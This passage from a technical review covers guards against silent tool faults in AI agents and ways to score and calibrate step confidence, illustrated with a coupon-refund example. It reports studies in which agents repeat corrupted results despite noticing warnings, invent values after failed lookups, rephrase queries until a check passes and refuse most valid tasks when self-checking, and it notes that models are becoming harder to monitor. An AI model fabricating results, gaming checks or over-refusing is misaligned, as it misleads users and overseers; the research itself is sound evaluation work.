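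In one simulation, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, reading back before retrying cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%, though each figure comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, reading back without retrying did at least as well as reading back and then retrying. For refunds, it may be safer to stop after an unclear result and alert someone.

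### Agents notice the problem and use the result anyway

Capable agents often fail to reject bad results on their own. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one and tested 14 models. The agents repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

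When two Qwen models passed on a corrupted calculation, their reasoning included mention of a conflict in 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated corrupted search or calculation results included a warning to the user. For six models, labeling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption of corrupted results only slightly, from 75.4% to 70.3%, and an instruction to verify conflicting results reduced it to 70.0%.

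Agents may answer without the data they need because nobody has given them an acceptable alternative. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that lacked the requested value. If the result had an error status, the model reported the failure. If the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers either presented an unsupported value or invented a reason for withholding it. Across all the faults, 14.1% of answers did one or the other, but this fell to 0.9% when the prompt required the model to begin by stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED".

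Giving a model permission to report a failure may not be enough when a tool returns a wrong but plausible value. The model can detect that "[REDACTED]" isn't an account balance, but not that 120 is the wrong number of liver samples.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

SilentGuard separately tests three things an agent might need to stop giving wrong numbers. *Evidence* is a test result showing that the response can't be right, such as a failed count identity. *Permission* is an instruction that allows the agent to answer that the value cannot be determined. *Enforcement* means that the harness acts on the failed check, regardless of what the agent chooses.

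In their benchmark, agents count how many of 400 catalog records match two or three conditions. The catalog returns only a total, so the agents can't inspect the records. The developers planted six types of fault, which persist no matter how often an agent repeats its query. They ran 36 tasks twice with each fault on seven open-weight models, and later on three GPT-5.6 models. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under these faults.

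| Model | No guard | Warning from the check | Warning and permission | Harness withholds the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (average) | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

The open-weight models detected the warnings. In an earlier version of the test, their average stated confidence was 1.00 in runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, but they still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the warned runs. Forty percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

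Allowing the agent to abstain made a large difference, but only when it also had evidence from a check. With a prompt that warned about unreliable tools and allowed the agent to abstain, but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. With both, the error rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across the open-weight models, so a company that relies on this combination would have to retest it whenever it changes models.

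An experiment with a language-model judge separates evidence from enforcement more directly. The judge labeled each result trustworthy or suspect, with or without seeing what the extra queries returned.

| | Judge advises the agent | Harness blocks suspect results |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| With the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Blocking didn't help when the judge had no evidence, because the judge couldn't identify which results to block. With evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents that received the flag as advice still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

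SilentGuard needs no judge. When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once. If the result fails again, the harness removes the count from the response and tells the agent why. It then accepts only a count from a query that passed. If the agent keeps giving another number, the harness rejects it twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

Hiding the failed number matters too. When the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the number visible, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. About half of the open-weight models' errors came from agents that kept changing the query until some version passed. These agents resemble the ones that got past a gate by repeating a blocked call.

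Letting the agent run the checks itself isn't a good substitute. When the GPT-5.6 models did this, they gave few wrong answers (4.5%), but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of them. With SilentGuard, accuracy on those tasks was 98.1%.

When a response breaks a learned rule, the harness normally only warns, because withholding data on a false alarm would block good data. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a rule that has held on $n$ clean responses as $1/(n+2)$. It withholds a value only if this rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean responses. No rule had more than 52 in the ToolMaze tests, so SilentGuard never withheld anything. It completed 36.0% of the tasks that contained silent faults, compared with 32.7% for the best combination of earlier methods.

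### What withholding a value costs

SilentGuard rarely finds the right answer under these faults. The open-weight models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of faulty runs, and their rate of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. One planted fault, which affects only queries containing "not", probably caused many of the lost correct answers. The original count was usually right in those runs, but the fault broke the check.

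A method that answers less often will also give fewer wrong answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any such monitor with one that withholds the same number of answers at random. The published rates for SilentGuard allow this comparison. For 1,000 tasks, of which 250 meet a silent fault, they imply roughly these numbers:

| | Answered | Right | Wrong |
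|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 900 | 680 | 220 |
| No guard, with 230 answers withheld at random | 670 | 505 | 165 |
| SilentGuard | 670 | 650 | 20 |

SilentGuard avoids about 200 wrong answers but loses about 30 right ones. It is less worthwhile where faults are rare, because the extra queries use the same resources when a result is correct. With SilentGuard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 without a guard and 47.2 with a judge. It also used almost three times as many tokens as an unguarded run. Checking every condition took an average of 5.2 extra queries, which could be a problem for an API that limits or charges for requests.

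If a fault is temporary, repeating the call works better. On ToolMaze faults that affected only one call, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so a harness should repeat only calls that read data.

The harness could also try to repair the answer by computing the count another way. On the faults the developers designed this method for, 57.3% of answers were right and only 3.0% were wrong. They then wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. The repair method returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. A "verified" label makes a wrong number worse because it discourages further checking.

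### Faults that pass the checks

On the same 216 tasks, SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, compared with 132 without a guard. All 53 came from faults that the count identity could not detect. Suppose a search for "liver" also matches 10 samples labeled "liver tumor". The API returns 40 samples that match and 80 that don't, and $40+80=120$, so the identity holds although the count is wrong. An API that gives consistently wrong answers can pass any test built only from those answers, so the harness would need an independent source to catch these errors.

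The 1.7% figure therefore applies only to the kinds of fault the developers planted in their own benchmark. They also tested agents on nine real APIs after changing one filter name in the documentation. With SilentGuard, the open-weight models' wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and their correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. On its own, checking requests against the published parameter list did just as well, with 21.0% wrong answers. For the GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%.

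Agents recovered the right answer much more often here because a rejected request came back with a list of the filter parameters the API accepts. Most of the remaining errors involved four APIs that take filters inside a free-text query, where that list can't reveal a mistake. Between 29% and 57% of answers from these APIs stayed wrong, compared with at most 6% from the other five.

When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid iNaturalist filter, the parameter list did not help and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard's other checks reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right. The agents could detect that the count was unreliable but could not work out how to correct the date.

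An agent can also change the user's request before any of these checks apply. In another *SilentProbe* test, models had to find certified pre-owned cars through a search API. Its documentation listed only "used" and "new", although the API also accepted a code for certified cars. In all 23 attempts, the models searched for "used" and received a plausible list of the wrong cars, even though the API had handled that search correctly. A refund agent could make the same mistake if a customer asked for store credit and the documentation listed only "card" and "bank transfer". The payment would go through, and reading it back would confirm that it matched the agent's request.

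## Getting a confidence estimate for a step

The checks described so far compare a step with something outside it, such as a payment record, a list of required steps or a second query. When there is nothing to compare it with, or the comparison would take as much work as redoing the step, we have to rely on a confidence estimate.

Computing the refund amount is a good example. A customer bought shoes for $60 and a jacket for $90, used a $15 coupon on the whole order, and now wants to return the shoes. The shop's policy spreads a discount over the items in proportion to their prices, so $6 of the coupon applies to the shoes and the right refund is $54. An agent that overlooks the coupon will propose $60.

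### What a step score can and cannot reveal

A useful score would be lower for $60 than for $54. But if the agent never checked whether the order was eligible, the $54 still deserves a high score, because the calculation is right. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) presents a method for scoring single tool calls and describes tau2-bench, where most failures were omissions, as the one setting where the method fails.

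A step score also reveals little about a wrong tool result that looks right. If the order search returns someone else's order for the same shoes, bought without a coupon, $60 is correct for that order and should get a high score. Lin and colleagues treat noisy tools and changing environments as an external source of uncertainty, which looking inside the model cannot measure.

Within these limits, there are six main ways to get a score. The overhead given for each is what it adds to a run of $T$ steps.

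| Source of the score | What it requires | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for a probability | Text only | $T$ short answers | Scores are too high, even for wrong outputs |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, or a second, open model | Almost nothing, or $T$ passes through the second model | A predictable value scores well even if it is wrong |
| Agreement among $k$ samples | Text only | About $k\times T$ generations | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |
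| Classifier on internal activations | The model's weights and labeled runs | Very little after training | It depends on the model and tasks in its training data |
| Trained verifier | Labeled steps | $T$ verifier calls after training | It misses errors unlike those in the labels |
| Reviewer told to look for faults | Text and read access to the evidence | $T$ reviews, each with several model calls | It can lower the scores of good work too |

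### Asking the model for a probability

The simplest method is to ask the agent, or another model, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that $60 is the right refund. This works with any model and costs little, but the ratings are often far too high, including those from current frontier models.

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. They then gave each completed run to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for the probability that the agent had succeeded.

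| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | AUROC of the stated probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73% | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks that use prepared skills) | 49% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business workflows) | 39% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The business workflows are the most similar to our refunds, and on them the stated probability was no better than chance at separating success from failure. Nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average success probability of about 97% to runs of which 39% succeeded. A much smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, ranked the runs somewhat better, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66. King and colleagues deliberately chose harder tasks, so the gap between stated probability and actual success rate may be smaller on routine work.

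Stated confidence does much better in some settings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions with web search and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. One possible reason is that these questions contain several clues, so an agent can check a candidate answer against each one. An agent may have no such check for a software repair or a business record.

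No score that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run. But they measured whether the score predicted a correct final answer, and a search can be done well and still find nothing useful, so their result is weak evidence about how well the models judged each step. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number.

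The type of tool can also affect confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use the tool. They averaged the model's stated confidence on only the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
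|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ), web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA), web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident simply because it has searched. In the refund workflow, the model's confidence after the order lookup would therefore be especially suspect. A calculator gives only partial protection, because it returns $60 for $150 minus $90 even if that is the wrong calculation for the refund.

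The two tools were tested on different kinds of question, so the contrast between them is less clear than the name "dichotomy" suggests. The prompted model also solved fewer mathematics problems with code than without it (4.4% against 12.2% on AIME 2024), so its lower confidence may partly reflect trouble with the tool. An average confidence of 87% on wrong answers is still very high. The study's models all had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

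Xuan and colleagues also trained models to state better probabilities, which requires access to the weights. One reward they tried was

$$R = Y-\lambda(q-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. With $\lambda=1$, calibration error on NQ fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. At $q=0$, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so a model can avoid a penalty by answering badly and admitting it. A revised reward gave every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy then rose slightly, to 46%, while the calibration error fell only to 0.30.

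### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens* and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the agent assigns 0.55 to "54" and 0.40 to "60" when it fills in the refund amount. The finished call contains only one amount, so the near-tie is visible only in the probabilities.

A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ of the $n$ tokens in the output:

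$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

If the call to the payment service has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one, the amount, with 0.55, the score is 0.96. The predictable tokens, such as field names and brackets, hide the model's uncertainty about the amount. Scoring only the tokens of the value itself is better.

Even then, a high probability shows only that the model was likely to write that value. If the agent's earlier reasoning gives the refund as $60, the agent will copy "60" into the call with a probability near 1.

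Many APIs for frontier models don't return token probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues get them from a second, smaller model with open weights. This model receives the same conversation, the tool's schema and the proposed call, and computes how likely it would have been to write that call. It generates no text, so scoring a call took a median of only 123 to 159 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The harness can compute the score while the tool runs, but a score meant to block a payment has to be ready before the payment tool runs.

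They tested three ways to use these probabilities on the arguments of a call or on the call as a whole:

- *Teacher forcing* uses the probability of the argument values as written. The second model might give "54" a probability of 0.60.
- *Request-PMI* subtracts the log-probability that the same value gets when the customer's request is removed. If "54" drops to 0.20 without the request, the score is $\log(0.60/0.20)\approx1.1$. A refund of the full $135, which might fall from 0.50 without the request to 0.05 with it, scores $\log(0.05/0.50)\approx-2.3$.
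- The *verdict* asks the second model whether the call is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", ignoring what it would have written.

The verdict worked best for judging a call or program as a whole, while teacher forcing and request-PMI worked best for finding wrong values. In one test, teacher forcing had a correlation of 0.41 with the accuracy of individual argument values, compared with 0.02 for the verdict. Either teacher forcing or request-PMI would therefore be a better choice than the verdict for computing an amount. The verdict was also close to chance (0.517) on tasks with a missing required argument.

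Zhao and colleagues compared these scores with the agents' stated confidence. For three agents making function calls, request-PMI had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than stated confidence. On 139 difficult programming problems, a large second model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own estimate. But over 2,439 items from five datasets, a smaller model's verdict was only 0.022 better than the agent's estimate. The paper doesn't name the agents' models, so readers can't look up the result for a particular model.

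Part of the gain comes from using the model's probabilities instead of its stated confidence. When Qwen3-32B judged the same calls with the same information, replacing the number it stated with the probability it assigned to its verdict raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. A model's probabilities apparently contain more information about its uncertainty than the round numbers it states.

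These scores can be higher for wrong calls than for correct ones. For example, the second model may assign a higher probability to a refund of $60, the list price, than to the correct $54, because most refunds don't involve a coupon. A gate that approves high scores will then approve the wrong calls, which makes this failure dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found such reversals in some of their data, so a shop needs to check the scores on a set of refunds with known answers to find out whether high scores indicate correct refunds or errors.

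### Sampling several times and measuring agreement

Another way to expose a near-tie is to have the agent compute the amount several times from the same starting point. If four of five samples give $54 and one gives $60, the agreement is 80%. The comparison should use meaning rather than wording, so that "$54", "54.00 USD" and "fifty-four dollars" count as one answer. *Semantic entropy* measures the spread over these groups:

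$$H=-\sum_{g}p_g\log p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. It is 0 if all five samples agree and about 0.50 for the split of four to one.

Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but taking five samples at each of the six refund steps requires 30 generations instead of 6. The harness can safely collect five proposed payment calls without executing any of them, but running the whole workflow five times could issue five refunds. Repeated runs that include steps with side effects should use a copy of the shop's systems.

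The method also works only if the model's answers vary. Zhao and colleagues drew five samples per call and found that two closed frontier models repeated the same call 94–96% of the time. On those models, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model's probabilities. On two open-weight models with more varied output, agreement scored 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model had no clear advantage. Before paying to sample every call, a team can resample a few dozen to see how often the answers differ.

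Even when the answers vary, sampling isn't always worth the extra runs. Li and colleagues had two of their models attempt every research question eight times and computed ten measures of agreement. In four of six comparisons, the confidence the agent stated at the end of a single run outperformed all ten. Agreement did better on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with an AUROC of up to 0.82, against 0.74 for stated confidence.

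Samples that share a wrong input will agree on a wrong answer. For example, if the conversation contains somebody else's order, all five calculations will use that order.

### Classifiers on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A classifier can learn which patterns in the activations tend to precede failure. This requires the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't do it. Running the classifier adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

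Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried two versions. One records the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression that predicts success. The other measures only how far the activations move between one stage of the run and the next, for example from the reasoning to the action, and summarizes these movements in 28 numbers.

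They tested both on three open-weight coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 shell tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 small Python problems. Three models and three kinds of task give nine comparisons. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| What the classifier uses | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall token probability | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
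| Changes in token probabilities over the run | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Movement of the activations | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Content of the activations at each action | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

Mammen and colleagues report that a method using the model's activations had the best AUROC in all nine comparisons, but this counts the better of two such methods each time. The method based on the content of the activations beat the best method without internal access in eight of the nine, while the one based on their movement had no advantage on average. A team that can read token probabilities but not activations would lose about 0.06 in AUROC, which is much less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

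For the DeepSeek model on shell tasks, the overall token probability resembled the constant forecaster from the first section, with a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48.

These classifiers score whole runs, because the labels record only whether the task succeeded. To score a refund calculation, a shop would have to train a classifier on the activations from that step, using hundreds of refund amounts labeled correct or incorrect. It would also probably have to retrain the classifier after changing the model, since another model's activations mean something different. There is no evidence yet about how well the method works on frontier models or on workflows longer than ten turns.

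### Verifiers trained on labeled steps

A *process reward model* is a separate model trained on intermediate steps that people or programs have labeled right or wrong. It gives each new step a score. An *outcome reward model* judges only the final result. For the refund amount, the shop would recompute the correct refunds for past orders, then train a process reward model on calculations that match them and calculations that don't. If enough of the examples involve coupons, the model should learn to give $60 a low score.

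The method's main drawback is that it needs labels, and may need new ones when the shop or the agent changes. A verifier trained before the shop introduced coupons had no examples of this mistake to learn from, and an agent with a newer model may make different mistakes. If ordinary code can produce the labels, as it can for refunds, that code could check every refund itself. A trained verifier is more useful for steps that people can judge but code can't, such as deciding which of two orders the customer meant.

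*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use past experience to estimate confidence without training a model. Before each action, a general-purpose model acting as critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task. After the run, a model reviews the whole trace several times and labels each step as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The harness stores these labels with the critic's original scores. When the agent next proposes a similar action, the critic receives past examples of both productive and unproductive steps. For example, if the critic once gave 95% to a refund that ignored a coupon, it would receive that case when the agent proposed a similar refund.

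They compared the critic with simpler scores on four benchmarks, using rules to label each step. These are the AUROCs with GPT-5.4 as the critic:

| Score | Recorded web tasks | Live web tasks | Phone apps | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Probability that the action is "true" | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
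| Critic with past examples | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

This is the most direct evidence here about single steps, because the critic scored each action before the agent took it. On web tasks, stated confidence was no better than chance, and wrong actions got higher token probabilities than right ones more than half the time. Past examples helped most on these tasks and made little difference on phone apps.

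A high score in this study means that the action moves the task forward, which isn't quite the same as being correct. Checking the return policy a second time, for example, would be correct but unproductive. The method can also miss silent failures, because a model assigns the labels by reading the trace. If a mistaken $60 refund causes no visible trouble, the model may label it productive, and the harness would then give it to the critic as a good example. A shop could prevent this by replacing the model's label with the accounting department's correction whenever there is one.

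### A reviewer told to look for faults

A reviewer can open files or query records before giving a score, so it may find evidence that the agent overlooked. The score depends partly on whether we ask the reviewer to confirm the work or to find errors in it.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and the same model estimated its chance of success at three points. Before starting, it could read the task and the code. During the work, it received the trace so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, in one version with an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. It could read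 and search the files but not run any tests.

The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets. Some of the averages are calculated from the published gaps.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Estimate after the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
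| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The estimates are much too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. Asking several models didn't help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

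The estimates before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the model had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the task's difficulty. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes per model, the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to settle this. For Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The overconfidence is far too large for the small sample to explain.

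The estimates made during the work may be the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a bad run early, because confidence fell by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

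Looking for bugs reduced the calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a change added a field to the data that a book catalog fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find problems noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail. A reviewer of the $60 refund might similarly open the order, find the coupon and look up how the policy divides it.

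Lowering the scores is useful only if they fall more for bad work than for good. For GPT, the instruction to look for bugs lowered estimates almost equally on failed tasks (12 points) and solved ones (11 points). Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's scores, a method covered in the next section, gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs, but the ranking stayed close to chance. Scores fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), which suggests that the reviewer found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

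The search for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. Reviewing a refund amount would cost less than reviewing a software change, but a shop would pay for every step it reviews. The shop could use a cheaper score to choose which steps to review.

Reviewers that read the agent's written reasoning may also learn less from it than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working.

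In a more structured review, King and colleagues have a model list the claims that must all be true for the task to have succeeded, then attach evidence from the trace to each one. The evidence can support the claim, undermine it or leave it unverified. A model scores every claim in a separate call, and the product of the scores is the estimate for the run. For the refund amount, the claims might be that $60 was the price of the shoes, that the agent applied the discount correctly, and that the arithmetic is right. If the coupon never appears in the trace, the second claim is unverified and should get a low score.

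With Qwen-3.8 27B, this reduced the calibration error on business workflows from 0.49 to 0.13, and it cost $0.04 to $0.07 per run across the benchmarks. Listing the claims wasn't enough by itself. In a separate test, a model given the full list of claims and their evidence had an error of 0.35 when it gave one overall score and 0.10 when it scored each claim.

The method helped the ranking much less. On business workflows, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.62 with Qwen-3.8 27B and from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On software repairs by Claude Code, it fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Multiplying several numbers below 1 always gives a smaller number, so part of the better calibration may simply come from lowering scores that were too high. The separate scores still help a reviewer, who can start by looking for the coupon if the discount has a low score.

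## Calibrating step confidence against what happened

If an agent gives a refund amount a confidence of 0.95, we can find out how much that number is worth by counting how many refunds with similar scores were right. The same count provides a correction for future scores. The procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what counts as a correct step.
2. Draw a random sample of past steps and label each one right or wrong.
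3. Group the steps by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its steps that were right.
4. Use one part of the sample to fit a correction that turns stated confidence into a realistic probability.
5. Test the corrected scores on the rest of the sample.
6. Repeat the procedure when the model, the prompt or the tools change.

The sample has to include low scores as well as high ones. If the harness stops runs with low scores, the runs that finish are not representative. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend turning off these controls during an evaluation or correcting for their effect.

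### What counts as a correct step

The simplest label records whether the step met its local goal. For example, a step that calculates a refund meets its goal if the amount equals what the policy allows, which anyone with the order and the policy can check. But a person watching a run usually wants to know whether the run can still succeed after that step.

These two labels can differ. An agent that computes $60 instead of $54 has failed the step, but the run can still succeed if the agent rereads the order before paying. If the agent instead computes $54 but uses its last permitted tool call to do so, it has met the local goal but can no longer issue the refund. As Lin and colleagues explain, we can't directly observe whether a run could still succeed, because this depends on every way it might continue and the trace contains only one.

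*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) labels every step with the final outcome of its run rather than judging each step separately. Hathidara considers the correctness of a single step ill-defined because long tasks allow many valid paths. This labeling takes little effort, but it marks a correct amount of $54 as a failure if the agent later sends the money to the wrong card.

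Outcome labels also make it easy to mistake a run's length for insight into its quality. Hathidara trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence at each step that matched the eventual outcome, then compared it with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output. These are the AUROCs in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Trained confidence | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence with their effect removed |
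|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The last column shows that the model had learned something beyond the position of a step, but in two environments position and length alone predicted the outcome better than the model did. The local goal is the better label for refund amounts because code can check it. The final outcome is the right label for forecasting how a run will end.

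Even a local goal can be strict or lenient. Zeng and colleagues scored the same confidence estimates against two sets of labels. One came from fixed rules, such as whether the action matched a recorded solution, and the other from a language-model judge that also accepted exploration and alternative routes. On recorded web tasks and phone apps, the two sets agreed on only 74–82% of steps. On live web tasks with GPT-5.4, the choice of labels even changed which method was better calibrated:

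| Source of the confidence | ECE with rule-based labels | ECE with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.528 | 0.188 |
| Critic with past examples | 0.171 | 0.199 |

An ECE for single steps therefore means little without the definition of a correct step.

### Where the labels come from

Exact checks are the best source of labels where they exist, as they do for refund amounts. ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out the remaining actions from any point in a task, so Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. This test is lenient, since 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's steps counted as correct although only 32% of its runs succeeded.

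Other steps need a person's judgment, such as deciding which of two orders a customer meant. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labeled every step in a collection of tool-using runs and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. If both experts make mistakes independently and at the same rate, this implies that each mislabels about 6% of steps. Labeling errors matter most for high scores. If 95% of the steps in a group are right, a labeler who is wrong 6% of the time will mark only about 90% of them as right, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 will look overconfident by five points. A team can reduce the problem by having a second person review every step marked wrong in its highest-scoring group.

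Annotators also need instructions on which step to blame for a failure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked the step that caused a failure separately from the first step where it became visible. In the refund workflow, the agent misses the coupon when it computes the amount, but the mistake may become visible only when the customer reads the closing message. An annotator who marks only the visible failure would label the calculation correct.

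A language model can do part of this work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which people and models answer the same questions about each step. Two models that labeled the same traces agreed 91% of the time, but both could have missed the same errors, so a person should check a sample of their labels.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much performance their critic loses by relying on a model's labels. They compared it with one version that received the true labels and another that had no past examples.

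| ECE of the critic (GPT-5.4) | No past examples | Model's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded web tasks | 0.318 | 0.176 | 0.169 |
| Phone apps | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.154 |

The model's labels were almost as useful as the true ones on the web tasks, but they provided only 61% of the possible improvement on phone apps.

### Continuing the run many times

We can estimate whether a run could still succeed by restarting it several times from the same point and counting the successes. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) defines the label for a step as $M/N$, where $M$ of $N$ continuations end correctly. Suppose the agent has just computed $60, and we continue the run eight times in a copy of the shop's systems. If the agent notices the coupon in two of the eight, the label is 0.25.

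Many researchers turn this share into a yes-or-no label. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so the mistaken $60 would count as correct. A weak continuing model might also fail all eight attempts after a correct calculation, marking the step as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both errors and notes that mistaken steps are more often counted as correct when models reconsider their own work.

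The label therefore depends on the model that continues the run as well as on the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such labels as highly sensitive to how the continuations are sampled. A team should continue each run with the agent it actually uses, and relabel the steps when it replaces that agent.

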